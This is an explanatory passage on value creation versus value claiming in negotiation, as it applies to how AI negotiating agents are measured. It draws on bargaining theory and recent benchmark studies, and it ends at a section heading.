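# Integrative and distributive bargaining skill in AI negotiating agents

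## Creating value and claiming value, and how each is measured

Negotiation is a discussion in which parties with partly opposed interests look for an agreement that each prefers to having none. A party can do well by finding terms that are worth more to everyone, which scholars call creating value or integrative bargaining. It can also take a larger share of what the terms are worth, at the other side's expense, which they call claiming value or distributive bargaining. Someone negotiating a job offer usually does both. The candidate may learn that an early start matters a great deal to the firm but hardly at all to the candidate, and offer one in exchange for something else. The two sides still have to bargain over salary.

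Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now negotiate. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) lists sales, procurement, marketplaces and contracts as areas where AI agents are beginning to act with direct economic consequences. If such agents bargain better as they become more capable, it matters which kind of bargaining improves. Getting better at creating value helps an agent's user and usually the other party too, whereas getting better only at claiming it moves money from people with weak agents to people with strong ones. Two agents that improve only at claiming may also fail to agree. The easiest number to record in an experiment is how much each side ended up with, but that number combines the effects of both skills.

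### Two issues and three deals

Suppose A and B are negotiating two issues, meaning terms the agreement must set, such as a price or a delivery date. They can divide each issue in any proportion. Getting all of issue one is worth 70 points to A and 30 to B, while getting all of issue two is worth 30 to A and 70 to B. If the talks fail, each gets 30 points.

A party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it can secure without a deal. The term comes from *Getting to Yes*, a negotiation guide by Roger Fisher and William Ury. The BATNA sets the party's reservation value, the worst deal it would still accept, which is 30 points for both A and B. Deals that leave both parties above their reservation values make up the zone of possible agreement. The zone is wide in this example, since A could push B down almost to 30 points and get just over 87, and B could do the same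 to A.

*BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2016) corrects several popular misreadings of the term. A party's BATNA may itself be a negotiated deal with somebody else. It may also depend on the other party in the current negotiation. For example, if one spouse in a reasonably content marriage refuses a proposal, the couple will very likely stay married and keep talking. Everyone has a BATNA, because some course of action, however bad, remains open after a refusal. The paper also traces the idea back to game theory, where it is called the "threat point" or "disagreement point".

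Gains from a deal only make sense when measured from this baseline. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark in which language models negotiate business-school cases, write the definitions out formally. If a deal gives party i a utility of u and its BATNA is worth b, then:

party i's surplus = u − b

joint surplus = the sum of both parties' surpluses

party i's share = party i's surplus ÷ joint surplus

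Zhu and colleagues call the joint surplus the "total pie" and the share the "pie share"; the plain word "surplus" will do for the joint figure here. It measures value creation, and the share measures value claiming. Three deals between A and B look like this:

| Outcome | A's points | B's points | Sum | Surplus | A's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 | undefined |
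| Even split of both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 50% |
| A takes issue one, B takes issue two | 70 | 70 | 140 | 80 | 50% |
| A takes issue one and half of issue two | 85 | 35 | 120 | 60 | 92% |

The even split looks fair but wastes 40 points. Both parties do better if A gives up its half of issue two, which A cares little about, in return for B's half of issue one. This kind of trade is called logrolling, and it works because the parties have different priorities. If both had valued the issues at 50 points each, no swap could have made both better off.

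A might reach the 85/35 deal by playing hardball, demanding everything on both issues, threatening to leave, and finally "conceding" half of issue two. The opening demand is an anchor, a number that pulls the final agreement towards itself. B still has a reason to sign because it ends up 5 points above its reservation value.

An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal. Between A and B, an impasse loses up to 80 points of surplus. But an impasse is a failure only if some deal would have left both parties better off. If each had an alternative worth 75 points, walking away would be right, because their alternatives would total 150 points and no deal is worth more than 140 to them combined.

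Value created and value claimed are both measured from the parties' alternatives, so a change in an alternative changes the measurements even if nobody bargains differently. If A's BATNA rises from 30 to 45 and the deal stays at 70/70, A's surplus falls from 40 to 25 and A's share from 50 to 38 percent. In practice, a better alternative also lets A hold out for better terms. Sebenius quotes the merger lawyer Martin Lipton's rough estimate that bringing in another bidder at the start is worth about 50 percent, against 1 or 2 percent for harder bargaining at the end. That is one practitioner's impression, but if it is roughly right, a large payoff can be very weak evidence of skill at the bargaining table. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by writing fixed alternatives into each side's instructions, but they then never observe an agent looking for a better one.

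### Where the distinction came from

Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management, drew the distinction in *Constructive Conflict* (1925), a lecture to business administrators. She separated domination, where one side wins, from compromise, where each side gives something up, and integration, where a solution satisfies both sides' desires. Her example came from a small room in the Harvard Library, where another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Neither lost anything, because the other reader wanted only fresh air and Follett wanted only to keep the north wind off her.

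The three deals in the table correspond roughly to her three methods, with 85/35 as domination, 50/50 as compromise and 70/70 as integration. The match is imperfect because neither reader in the library sacrificed anything, whereas a party that logrolls gives ground on the issue it cares about less. The window is an example of a more inventive kind of value creation, in which the parties add an option they had not been considering. An experiment with a fixed set of issues and scores leaves little room for that kind, which is one reason to be cautious about what a high score for value creation means.

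Follett also saw that claiming value can get in the way of creating it. In a Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid workers were earning about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could take the figure seriously, and the demand didn't help the employers learn what the workers really thought they should have. Follett's remedy was for both sides to be open about what they really wanted.

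Richard Walton and Robert McKersie built the contrast into a theory in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), which drew on transcripts of bargaining between unions and companies. As Walsh summarizes it in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, one side's gain in distributive bargaining is necessarily the other's loss, while in integrative bargaining the parties reframe or enlarge the matter in dispute so that both can gain. The theory's other two parts cover how the parties shape each other's attitudes and how each side reaches agreement within its own ranks.

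*Negotiating Transformation* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton, 1989) restated the theory a generation later. In its account, distributive tactics centre on building power and convincing the other side that one has it, while integrative tactics centre on exchanging accurate information and exploring underlying interests. The same act can help with one and damage the other. If A truthfully tells B that issue two matters little to A, the pair can find the 70/70 deal. But B has also learned that A cares mostly about issue one, and can demand a large concession in return for it. Negotiation scholars call this tension the negotiator's dilemma.

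Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues also describe examples of each approach from American companies in the 1980s. When Xerox announced that it would subcontract about 150 jobs, its union replied that it could not cooperate with the company in some areas while losing jobs in others. The two sides gave a team of hourly employees six months to look for savings, and the team found more than the $3 million needed to keep the work in house, partly by changing work rules. At the car-parts maker AP Parts, by contrast, management opened with hard bargaining, the union responded more strongly than anyone expected, and a violent seven-month strike followed. The researchers call their findings from these case studies preliminary, but the cases do show that the parties often have to discover the surplus at stake, and that pushing for a bigger share can destroy it.

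Fisher and Ury brought integrative bargaining to a mass audience. Wolters Kluwer's *From theory to practice* summarises their 1981 method as advice to separate the people from the problem, focus on interests and not positions, invent options for mutual gain and insist on objective criteria. They borrowed Follett's library story, according to Kluwer Mediation Blog's *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (2021). Their book also presents the BATNA as the answer to a question about claiming value, namely what to do if the other side is more powerful.

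The mathematical treatment owes most to Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard. The National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2022) credits his 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation* with establishing negotiation analysis as a discipline in a field that had been mostly "art and folklore". Raiffa's later textbook analyzes distributive bargaining using reservation values and zones of agreement, and integrative bargaining by scoring every issue for each party and searching for efficient contracts. In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, Raiffa summarizes how value is created as "differences beget joint gains". Parties can differ in their priorities, but also in how they value time, how much risk they will bear, or what they expect to happen. For example, suppose an inventor thinks a drug has an 80 percent chance of regulatory approval and the buyer thinks it has a 40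 percent chance. By their own estimates, a bonus of 10 payable only on approval is worth 8 to the inventor and costs the buyer 4.

Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club* recounts an objection that Sebenius raised in 2015 to the labels "distributive" and "integrative". The labels properly describe what negotiators do, but people had come to attach them to issues, as though money were distributive by nature. A sum of money can become part of a joint gain once somebody links it to another issue. People had also come to treat the labels as two separate kinds of negotiation. Sebenius argued that the two processes are bound together, because the way a pair creates value can heavily affect who ends up with it. He preferred "creating value" and "claiming value", terms from a 1986 book he wrote with David Lax.

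### Splitting a gain into its two parts

Because A's surplus equals A's share multiplied by the joint surplus, any change in it has two possible sources, and simple arithmetic separates them:

change in A's surplus = (mean share × change in joint surplus) + (mean joint surplus × change in share)

Each mean is taken over the two deals being compared. The left-hand term is the part due to creating value, and the right-hand term is the part due to claiming it. The two terms add up exactly to the total.

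Moving from the even split to logrolling raises the surplus from 40 to 80 and leaves A's share at one half. Creation therefore contributes 0.5 × 40 = 20 points, which is A's entire gain, and claiming contributes nothing.

Moving from logrolling to the hard bargain raises A's surplus by another 15 points, from 40 to 55, but the make-up of this gain is quite different. A claims a larger share of the total surplus, about 92 percent instead of 50, which adds about 29 points at the mean total surplus of 70. The total surplus also shrinks from 80 to 60, which reduces A's gain by about 14 points at A's mean share of 71 percent. B's surplus falls from 40 to 5, a loss of 35 points compared with A's net gain of 15.

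A's score rose from 50 to 70 to 85. The first step raised both parties' scores, but the second lowered B's by 35 to raise A's by 15. A did become a better negotiator in a sense, but an observer who saw only A's scores could not tell that the second gain came at B's expense.

How much of A's gain counts as creating value and how much as claiming it depends on the comparison deal. When the hard bargain is compared directly with the even split, the formula attributes about 14 points to creating and 21 to claiming. If the same change is calculated in two steps, by way of the logrolled deal, the totals are 6 and 29. The overall gain is 35 either way. Both answers are valid because the hard bargain has more surplus than the even split but less than the logrolled deal, which is the best trade. Anyone who reports that a model's advantage is "mostly claiming" therefore has to name the deal it is being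 compared with.

A smaller problem arises with averages over many negotiations. Suppose half of A's talks end at 70/70 and half at 85/35. A's average surplus is 47.5, but multiplying A's average share (71 percent) by the average joint surplus (70) gives nearly 50. The two figures differ because A's share is larger when the joint surplus is smaller. Dividing A's average surplus by the average joint surplus (47.5/70) instead gives a share of 68 percent, which makes the formula hold.

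The formula separates the results of creating and claiming value only after the fact, so it cannot establish that A could have had one without the other. If Sebenius is right about how closely the two are linked, A often could not have.

### When the talks might fail

So far every deal has closed. Hard bargaining puts that at risk, since B may take offence, doubt that A's demands are serious, or decide that 5 points are not worth the trouble. (Zhu and colleagues define the zone of agreement strictly for a similar reason: a party that gains nothing from a deal may prefer to walk away from the effort and risk.) The quantity that matters to A is then an expected gain:

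expected gain = probability of agreement × share × surplus

The logrolled deal gives A a gain of 40, and the hard bargain gives A 55 if it closes and nothing otherwise. If the logrolled deal is certain, the hard bargain has a higher expected gain for A only when it closes more than 40/55 of the time, or about 73 percent.

At exactly that rate, A gains nothing from the pressure, while the pair's expected surplus falls from 80 to about 44 and B's expected gain falls from 40 to under 4. In the decomposition, A gains 26 points by claiming more and loses 26 because deals are smaller and less frequent.

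How often a hard bargain must close to be worthwhile depends on the alternative. If the cooperative approach succeeds 90 percent of the time, the hard bargain needs to close just 65 percent of the time. If A's realistic alternative is the even split, because neither party can find the trade, 36 percent is enough. Hard bargaining can therefore help a negotiator who is poor at creating value and hurt one who is good at it, even against the same opponent.

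How researchers score an impasse matters just as much. Some possibilities:

- Leave failed talks out of the average. The hard bargainer then always scores 85 and always looks better than the logroller, even if most talks collapse.
- Give each side its BATNA, as Zhu and colleagues do. The threshold is 73 percent.
- Charge a penalty. Tabacof and Joglekar place each party's utility on a scale from 0, its worst feasible contract, to 1, its best, and score a failed negotiation at −0.3. Applied to A's points, a penalty on that scale would raise the threshold to 87 percent.

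Tabacof and Joglekar chose a penalty so that their selling agent always earned more from its worst feasible contract than from no contract. This is a reasonable way to train a salesperson, but it gives the agent no reason to learn when to walk away. They report the score on closed deals separately and note that it can rise while the overall score falls.

The deal rate, the share of talks that end in agreement, is a poor measure of value creation on its own. An agent that accepts every offer closes every deal, including those that leave its user worse off than no deal would. Tabacof and Joglekar write that deal rate "conflates agreeableness with competence". If B offered A 25 points and A accepted, the deal rate would rise even though A would be 5 points worse off than with no deal.

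The remedy is to include cases in which nobody should agree. Zhu and colleagues screened candidate models with a scenario that had no zone of possible agreement, and kept only those that reliably walked away. A few of these still sometimes accepted deals worth less than their BATNA, which the researchers suspect may reflect a bias towards closing. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 had the worst record of accepting such deals, yet it also had the lowest deal rate of all the models, at about 79 percent. A low deal rate therefore doesn't show that a model turns down bad deals.

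### Adding up points that belong to different people

A deal is Pareto-efficient when no change could help one party without hurting the other. The even split fails this test because both parties prefer the logrolled deal, 70/70. The hard bargain has a lower total than the logrolled deal, 120 compared with 140, but that doesn't by itself mean it fails the test.

The hard bargain is efficient because it leaves no trade that both sides would accept. A already has all of issue one, so B can gain only if A gives up some of issue one or issue two, and either would hurt A. The logrolled deal is also efficient, but the two deals differ in how much each side gets and in their total value.

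Calling the hard bargain a loss of 20 points of "joint gain" therefore requires the extra assumption that a point to A and a point to B count the same. Joint welfare, the sum of the two parties' scores, and joint surplus both rest on this assumption. But each party's points only record that party's preferences, and multiplying all of A's points by three would describe the same preferences equally well. This would change neither party's choices nor the set of Pareto-efficient deals, but the logrolled deal would total 280 and the hard bargain 290, reversing their ranking. The hard bargain has the higher total whenever one of A's points counts for more than two and a third of B's.

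Tabacof and Joglekar's 0-to-1 scale is one way to set the exchange rate. It treats the distance between the worst and best contract as equally important for both parties. The A and B example does the same, since each party's points run from 0 to 100. This convention is sensible for comparing negotiators on the same scenarios, but it gives a party with little at stake as much weight as a party with a great deal at stake.

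The sum of the parties' points is a more meaningful measure when they can pay each other. If each point is worth a dollar to both A and B and payments are allowed, the hard bargain is no longer efficient, because they could agree on the logrolled deal instead and have B pay A 20. That would leave A with 90 and B with 50, which both prefer to 85 and 35. In a negotiation with a freely adjustable price, a larger surplus can therefore make everyone better off. The sum is less meaningful when the parties cannot pay each other or care about things they will not price. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark assumes preferences that fit on a point scale and add up across issues, whereas real users often struggle to state their preferences and may refuse some trades outright, such as safety for money.

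When a study of AI agents reports an improvement in "joint welfare", both parties' scores may have risen, or the sum may have risen while one party's score fell. It helps to check which happened, because the second result is a gain only on the researcher's chosen scale, while the first is a gain on any scale.

### Mirror play and cross-play

Researchers also choose each agent's opponent, and this choice largely determines which skill they can observe. The opponent can be another copy of the same model (mirror play) or a different model (cross-play).

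In mirror play, a model negotiates against a copy of itself. Any share one copy gains, the other loses, so the model's average share over both seats is one half however aggressively it claims value. Models can then differ only in how much surplus they produce and how often they reach a deal. In the A and B example, two copies of a model that always splits every issue evenly would produce a surplus of 40, while two copies of a model that finds the logrolling trade would produce 80. Zhu and colleagues use mirror play with a multi-issue job offer to measure what they call collaborative value creation.

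Aggressive claiming can still lower the mirror-play score, however. A model that plays hardball against itself and closes at 85/35 averages only 60 per side, and if the two copies deadlock, they score nothing. A low score may therefore come from missing the trade or from too much aggression, and one has to read the transcripts to tell which. A high score is also ambiguous, because two copies of one model share habits of phrasing and ideas of a natural compromise, which could make agreement easier than it would be with a different negotiator.

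In cross-play the shares no longer cancel, so it is natural to rank models by them. Zhu and colleagues base their leaderboard on the difference between the two models' shares of the surplus, after correcting for who spoke first and for any advantage built into a role. That difference is zero for both the even split and the logrolled deal, and 83 percentage points for the hard bargain. A model would therefore gain nothing by doubling the surplus for itself and every opponent, but would reach the top of the ranking by destroying a quarter of the surplus and taking most of the rest.

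Even so, a cross-play ranking does not measure toughness alone. When several issues are open, a model that cannot keep track of its own priorities may concede the issues worth most to it, and so lose share even if it bargains hard. Bargaining over a single price avoids this problem, but then the only way to create value is to close a deal that might have failed.

Researchers don't have to rank agents on shares alone. They can hold the opponents and scenarios fixed, change only the agent under study, and record both sides' results. Tabacof and Joglekar do this with sellers before and after training. They have every seller face the same two buyers with the same private priorities, and they record joint welfare as well as the seller's own score. If the seller's and buyer's scores both rise, the seller has learned to create value, but if the buyer's score falls by as much as the seller's rises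 on the same scale, the seller has only learned to claim more of it.

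## What bargaining theory predicts about skilled bargainers

Economists usually model bargaining by working out what perfectly rational parties would do. Everyone in such a model is already as skilled as possible, but one can still ask how a stronger or weaker bargainer would change the outcome. Rational parties with full information lose no surplus and only have to settle how to divide it. If they have private information or can commit themselves to a demand, skill at claiming value can shrink the surplus.

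### When each side knows what the other wants

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two rational people would reach if each knew the other's preferences exactly. Nash did not model offers and counteroffers, but set out conditions that a sensible outcome should meet:

- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
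- Ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.
- Rescaling one party's points changes nothing.

Only one outcome meets all four. It is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their BATNAs:

(u₁ − b₁) × (u₂ − b₂)

For the two parties who valued one issue at 70 points and the other at 30, the product is 1,600 for the logrolled deal, 400 for the even split and 275 for the hard bargain.

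In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it at 2 points and Jack values it at only 1, because Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains. If Bill kept the ball, the sum of their gains would rise from 17 to 18, but Jack's gain would fall to 4 and the product would fall from 60 to 56. If they could also use money, and a point was worth a dollar to each, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack $5, and each would gain 9 points.

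Nash made efficiency a condition of the solution, so skill cannot affect it. Skill cannot affect the division either, because Nash also assumed that the parties are "equal in bargaining skill". For a given set of possible deals, only the disagreement point, or pair of BATNAs, can change the split. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and its owner would accept anything above $12,000. Nash's price is $16,000. If another bidder offers the owner $14,000, the price rises to $17,000. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends the theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other and so compete over the disagreement point.

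Economists added a weight to each party's gain to model bargainers of unequal strength. When the parties can freely pay each other, a party's weight equals the fraction of the surplus it receives. A "stronger" bargainer therefore takes more of the same surplus by definition, so the formula cannot be evidence that real skill works that way.

Ariel Rubinstein replaced Nash's conditions with a procedure in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1, and each refusal costs them a round. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today, so a higher factor means more patience. Let x be the first party's share when it proposes, and y the second party's share when it proposes. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

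x = 1 − d₂y

y = 1 − d₁x

Substituting one equation into the other gives the first mover's share:

x = (1 − d₂) ÷ (1 − d₁d₂)

With d₁ = 0.9 and d₂ = 0.8, the more patient party gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71 percent, if it moves first and about 64 percent if it moves second. In both cases the parties agree in the first round and lose nothing to delay, and patience decides the division. Patience can also be set by someone else. In experiments with language models, the split depends on the patience that researchers write into the prompt.

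The parties in Rubinstein's model never make mistakes, but the model can be used to calculate the loss from one. If the patient first mover asks for only half, the other party accepts and gains the difference, and no surplus is lost. If the first mover asks for 80 percent, the other party refuses and makes the next proposal, which gives the first mover about 64 percent a round late, worth 58 percent today. The refusing party does no worse than if it had received the correct offer, so the first mover bears the whole loss. Learning to ask for more would therefore only transfer value between the parties, while learning to stop asking for too much would prevent the loss from delay. The effect of becoming more skilled depends on which mistake the bargainer was making before.

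### When each side has a secret

Parties in real negotiations seldom know each other's reservation values. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this alone can make full efficiency impossible. Their theorem has several conditions:

- One seller and one buyer bargain over a single indivisible object. Both are risk-neutral, and each one's value for the object simply adds to or subtracts from money.
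- Each party knows its own value but only the probability distribution of the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in its range, with positive probability density throughout, and the two ranges overlap.
- Either party can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider subsidizes the trade.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure leads self-interested parties to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof covers haggling as well as formal auctions because Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any equilibrium of any bargaining game gives the same results as a procedure in which both parties report their values to a go-between and have no reason to lie. They therefore only needed to rule out efficient procedures of that kind.

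A buyer who understates the object's value pays less whenever the trade still goes through, so an efficient procedure has to reward the buyer for telling the truth. It has to reward the seller too. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, the expected gain from efficient trade is about $16.67. Rewarding both sides enough would take twice that amount, so someone outside the trade would have to supply the other $16.67.

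Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed what rational parties do under one simple rule in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two, and otherwise they don't trade. With values spread evenly from $0 to $100, there is an equilibrium in which they submit:

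seller's price = ⅔ × seller's value + $25

buyer's price = ⅔ × buyer's value + $8.33

A seller who values the object at $40 asks for $51.67. A buyer who values it at $80 offers $61.67, and they trade at $56.67. But a buyer who values it at $60 offers only $48.33, so there is no sale, though one would have gained the pair $20 in total. Under these formulas, the parties trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. They miss about 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but because these are the least valuable ones, the parties still capture about 84 percent (27/32) of the possible gains.

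Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that 84 percent of the possible gains from trade is the most that any procedure can achieve here for two self-interested bargainers, however skilled they are. Two bargainers who reported their true values would get all of the gains.

The same formulas give a rough idea of what happens as bargainers learn to shade their prices:

- If both submit their true values, each gains $8.33 on average.
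- If one learns to shade by the formula and the other stays honest, the shader's average rises to $10.59 and the honest party's falls to $5.27. The total drops by about 5 percent.
- If both shade, each averages $7.03, which is less than when neither did.

Tests against only honest opponents would show a clear improvement for an agent that shades its offers. But most of its gain would come from the other party, and it would disappear once opponents learned to shade their offers too.

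The theorem applies only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an exception in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that money simply adds to utility and found natural cases where efficient trade is possible. The theorem also concerns a single object, which leaves no room for logrolling. Economists are still working on richer cases, and Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, describe two agents negotiating over two assets as a "minimal departure" from the classical problem.

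Parties who cannot commit to a single final offer may lose value through delay. Peter Cramton's *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984) models repeated offers between two parties who keep their values private. They have to reveal something about those values before they can agree, and they often trade only after a delay that makes the deal worth less to them.

Self-interested bargainers can still produce more for the group than generous ones. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips whose values were mostly private. They compared humans, two language models from 2024, and programs that calculated which proposal would bring them the largest expected gain. The programs made aggressive proposals that the other players often refused, yet groups of these programs captured 74 to 80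 percent of the maximum surplus. In the medium-difficulty version, language models reached up to 62 percent and humans 59, although the language models made more generous offers, which were usually accepted.

One likely reason is that the programs learned from refusals. After each response, they discarded any guess about the other players' values that was inconsistent with it, which helped them find chips that another player valued much more or less than they did. Finding those gaps creates value even when a program is trying only to increase its own share. Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player, so their experiment cannot show how much the programs would have taken from the more generous models.

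### When a party can tie its own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling separated an "efficiency" aspect of bargaining from a "distributional" one and dealt with the second. He argued that phrases such as "bargaining skill" mislead because intelligence and skill in debate are not always advantages. Negotiators often win by making it impossible for themselves to concede, and a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as stubborn as someone who really is.

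In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than walking away. A seller who knows about the bet and would still gain from selling at $16,000 does best to accept. The buyer gets the lower price by giving up the freedom to pay more without a penalty, and doesn't have to deceive anyone.

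A principal can get the same effect by sending an agent with instructions that the agent cannot change and the other side can see. AI agents with fixed written instructions would meet these conditions if they could prove to each other what the instructions were. A smarter agent is not necessarily better at this, because if it is known to reconsider whenever a concession makes sense, its opponent has a reason to hold out.

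Binding oneself to an offer is risky because the other side may do the same. Schelling imagined two parties who bargain by letter, each bound by an offer once they sign it. If both sign before the other's letter arrives, they are committed to incompatible positions and there is no sale.

The ability to commit to a demand can leave both parties worse off. Suppose two parties are dividing a surplus of 100, and each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to a demand for 80 or stay flexible. Two flexible parties split the surplus evenly, a flexible party accepts 20 from a committed one, and two committed parties get nothing. If neither has a reason to expect the other to yield, the equilibrium is for each to commit 60 percent of the time. The talks then fail 36 percent of the time and each party averages 32, compared with 50 if both stayed flexible. If the parties can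 commit to a demand for 90 instead, the talks fail 64 percent of the time and the average drops to 18. The game also has equilibria in which one particular party always commits and the other always yields. No surplus is lost in these, but two evenly matched strangers have no way to tell which of them should commit.

Most real commitments are only partly binding, and a party can back down if it accepts some loss of money or reputation. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) recounts Vincent Crawford's 1982 proof that rational parties can end in disagreement if the amount each would lose by backing down is private information. When large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. This is because a party that expects its opponent to back down has more reason to try a hard demand, and sometimes both parties find that they would lose too much by backing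 down.

In 2020 the economist Rasmusen modelled bargaining in which each side chooses how tough to be. Being tougher wins a larger share but makes the talks more likely to break down. This pushes evenly matched parties towards an equal split, because whoever is getting more has more to lose if the talks fail.

Schelling's essay also gives a reason not to treat every trade across issues as a sign of integrative skill. Two projects each cost 3, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Only one party can carry out any given project, and they cannot pay each other. If they discuss the projects separately, A will never do one, so B does both, and A gains 4 while B gains 2. If B can link the projects and credibly threaten to drop both unless A does one, A gives in. A then gains 1 and B gains 5. This is a package deal across two issues, but the total surplus is 6 in both cases, so the linkage only moves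 value from A to B.

### The negotiator's dilemma as a game

*The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), by David Lax and James Sebenius, examines the negotiator's dilemma, in which openness helps two parties create value but makes each easier to exploit. An essay on their argument, *What Does it Mean to Create or Claim Value?* (2003), compares these incentives to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but if neither cooperates, both end up worse off than if they both had.

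The essay gives no numbers, but the deals from the two-issue example can supply them. A's points come first in each cell:

| | B discloses its priorities | B conceals them |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses its priorities** | 70, 70 | 35, 85 |
| **A conceals them** | 85, 35 | 50, 50 |

If both disclose, they logroll. If only one does, the other exploits what it has learned, and if neither does, they miss the trade and split everything evenly. A does better by concealing whether B discloses (85 points against 70) or conceals (50 against 35), and B faces the same choice. Two parties who each reason correctly about their own interests therefore end up with a combined 100 points instead of 140.

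More skill could help in at least two ways. A party could learn to infer the other's priorities from the pattern of its offers. It could also learn to disclose its own priorities with less risk, for example by saying which issue matters most but not how little it would accept overall. Either skill would change the numbers in the table, so the dilemma is not a fixed limit on what skilled negotiators can achieve.

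Repeated meetings can change the choice even if the payoffs in each meeting stay the same. Suppose A and B expect to meet again, and each would stop disclosing for good after being exploited once. Exploiting the other gains 15 points now and loses 20 in every later meeting. Staying open is worthwhile if the chance of another meeting after each one is at least 15/35, or about 43 percent. The essay adds that negotiators can talk and build a relationship, which players in a standard prisoner's dilemma cannot do.

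If mutual concealment (the bottom-right cell) leads to an impasse, each party gets its BATNA of 30 instead of 50. A party facing a determined concealer would then do better to disclose and take 35. The game becomes a contest over who yields first, as with Schelling's commitments, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Bac (2001), in *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations*, found something similar when parties can make "misleading" offers designed to claim value. Early rounds may end in an impasse, and serious efforts to create value tend to come closer to the deadline.

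### Searching together before dividing the gains

Most of these models assume the surplus already exists. *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024) adds an earlier stage in which the parties search for it. They begin with a known fallback and an alternative that may be better. In the integrative stage, they investigate the alternative together, each at some cost, and both see the findings. In the distributive stage, they choose the option with the higher expected total value and divide any gain according to their bargaining power.

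Chang and colleagues model each party as having two strengths. Its "negotiation ability" is high if investigating costs it little, and its bargaining power is the fraction of the gain it will later receive. They call the product of the two its "negotiation affinity". Parties with equal affinity agree on how much to investigate, but a party whose affinity is too low refuses to investigate at all, because its share of any discovery would not cover its costs.

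They illustrate this with a stylized version of a dispute in Iraq between farmers and an oil company. Evicting the farmers is worth 0 to the farmers and 400 to the company. Letting them keep farming for a few years is worth 100 to the farmers and 500 to the company if the two uses of the land are compatible, and nothing to either if they aren't. If the odds of compatibility are even, continued farming has an expected total value of 300, so without further investigation the company evicts. The parties would switch to continued farming only if they became at least two-thirds confident that the uses were compatible.

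If investigating costs both sides equally and the company has 60 percent of the bargaining power, both can gain from investigating. If the company has 80 percent, the farmers can no longer expect to recover their costs, so they decline to investigate and the eviction goes ahead. The company then gets 400 with no share of any gain, so its extra strength at claiming value has left it worse off. In this model, a party's payoff rises with its bargaining power up to a point and then falls, and a party with all the power gains nothing.

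Greater ability to create value also has mixed effects. If the company gets better at investigating, the farmers benefit at first because the two sides learn more. Beyond a certain point the farmers start to lose, because the company wants a more thorough search than suits them and has the power to push for it. The farmers would do best if the company's ability were about two-thirds of their own, which would exactly offset its greater bargaining power.

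Better alternatives can also hinder the search. If eviction becomes worth 460 to the company instead of 400, the parties need to be about 77 percent confident before they switch. The search is then less likely to succeed, and the farmers give up on it even though their own alternative has not changed. If one party's alternative improves by exactly as much as the other's worsens, the search and the surplus stay the same and only the division of the surplus changes.

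Chang and colleagues considered two remedies. When power is very unequal, the stronger party can pay the weaker one to join the search, much as timeshare sellers offer free holidays to people who will sit through a presentation. Banning payments can also leave both better off, because the stronger party can no longer take most of what they find.

The model leaves out deception. Both parties start with the same information and see the same evidence, so neither risks anything by being open, and the negotiator's dilemma does not arise. Even so, expecting a hard bargain later is enough to keep them from looking for a better deal now.

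### Which skill comes first

Bargaining theory explains what happens when a party has more patience, more power or a better way of searching for deals, but not how a party acquires these advantages or in what order. A more capable AI agent might first get better at comparing packages and finding trades it used to miss, or it might first get better at estimating how little the other side will accept. Some abilities would help with both. For example, an agent that can infer its opponent's priorities can use them to propose a logrolling trade or to demand more in return for the issue the opponent needs. All of these would count as rational improvements in bargaining models, and only observation can show which ones agents make.

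## Experiments with human negotiators

Researchers usually study how people negotiate by pairing up volunteers, giving each one a role with private instructions, and scoring the agreement they reach. Some exercises involve only a price, while others have several issues, so that the agreement affects the total surplus as well as how it is divided. Pairs tend to create more value when they find out what the other side wants and don't settle too early. A negotiator who aims high and concedes slowly tends to claim more value but also risks ending up with nothing.

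### The fixed-pie error

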